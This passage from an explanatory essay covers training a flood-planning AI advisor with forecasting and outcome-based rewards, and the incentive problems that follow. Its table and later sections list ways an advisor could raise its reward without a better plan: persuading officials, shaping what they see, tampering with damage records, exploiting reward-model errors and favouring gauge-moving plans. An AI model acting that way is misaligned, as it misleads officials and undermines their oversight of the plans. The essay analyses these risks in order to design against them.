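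The gains for GPT-OSS-120B came more from better calibration than from better ranking. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, it assigned the higher probability to the one that happened 74.1% of the time, up only slightly from 72.5%. Best-of-n depends entirely on ranking, so an advisor's choice of plan might improve less than its Brier score suggests. About 28.5% of the test events happened, so always answering 28.5% would have scored 0.204. By the earlier formula for squared error, a score of 0.165 corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.44, for events 7 to 90 days away.

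Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, with names or places as answers instead of yes or no. Their 8-billion-parameter model did better on a version of the Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B without this training. Rewarding both correct answers and the Brier score worked best. Rewarding only correct answers made the model badly overconfident, while rewarding only the Brier score led it to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Training made the model worse at forecasting when the researchers left hints of the answers in the questions.

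Like the forecasting contests, these results are limited to questions that resolve within weeks or months. Chandak and colleagues also left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them, and a flood plan is a long written forecast. A developer could still score the parts of a plan that resolve early. Stages predicts maximum water levels at six gauges in year five, so the city can check those predictions long before 2045.

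### The cost of rewarding real results

The forecasting models could not influence the events they trained on, because those events had already happened. An advisor can influence the results it is rewarded for if the city carries out its plans. MONA's short reward horizon removes the incentive to move the flood gauges, but rewarding the advisor for low recorded damage would bring it back.

Rewarding the advisor for accurate forecasts of its own plans also encourages it to recommend safe plans with little benefit. If a plan has a 60% chance of saving $100 million and the advisor states that chance exactly, its forecast still has an average Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. An equally exact forecast for a plan with a 99% chance of saving $1 million scores about 0.01, so the advisor would get more reward for recommending that plan.

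| What earns the advisor reward | How it could earn more without a better plan |
|---|---|
| Officials' rating today | Persuade the officials |
| Officials' rating in year three | Influence what they see by year three |
| Recorded damage over 20 years | Influence the records |
| Rating today from a reward model trained on older plans' results | Exploit the reward model's remaining errors |

The last option uses results to correct the ratings rather than to reward the advisor. The developer trains a reward model on plans whose results are known, then uses it to score each new plan as soon as the advisor writes it. Even a small correction can help. In the earlier model of soundness and persuasion, with both traits equally easy to change, moving the officials' weights 14% of the way toward the traits' true effects on outcomes is enough to stop training from doing harm.

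Learning the true effects could take a lot of data, though. With that model's original variances, even researchers who could measure both traits exactly would need about 1,600 finished plans for an 80% chance of detecting that persuasion does damage, and nobody has that many comparable flood plans with 20 years of results.

The reward model also needs to be updated as the advisor changes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system that learned to propose AI experiments, with rewards based on another model's predictions of the results. When the predictor stayed fixed, its accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than guessing. By the earlier conversion, the correlation fell from about 0.64 to −0.40. A predictor that the researchers regularly updated with real results kept an accuracy of 61%. The system trained on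 the fixed predictor also increased its share of one overrated type of proposal from 30% to 79%. In the other run, the first update cut that share to 8%.

This is good evidence that real results can keep a reward model useful even when the advisor is rewarded only with predicted scores. But the fourth update alone used 236 completed experiments. A flood advisor would finish training before any of its own plans produced a result, so updates to its reward model would have to rely on early signs, older plans and short-term forecasts.

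Correcting the raters this way leaves the advisor with much less incentive to tamper with results. If the developer freezes the reward model before the advisor writes a plan, later events on the river can't change that plan's reward. The advisor can still earn a higher reward through persuasion wherever the results haven't corrected the raters' errors.

The reward model can also reintroduce tampering. Suppose some old schemes moved their gauges uphill and so recorded less damage. A reward model trained on those records will give high scores to plans that move gauges uphill, and the advisor will learn to recommend such plans without looking ahead. The developer therefore needs a measure of damage that the plans can't easily distort, and officials who can reject a plan however well it scores.

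A weaker incentive to produce plans that look good early builds up over successive advisors. This year's early results will correct next year's reward model, so plans that look good early will raise the scores of similar plans later. Training doesn't reward an advisor for raising those later scores as long as each plan counts as a separate episode. But if the developer keeps the advisors with the best early results, it will select for plans that look good early, even if no advisor intends that. The developer could get an independent check by keeping some cities' results out of both the reward model updates and the choice of advisor.
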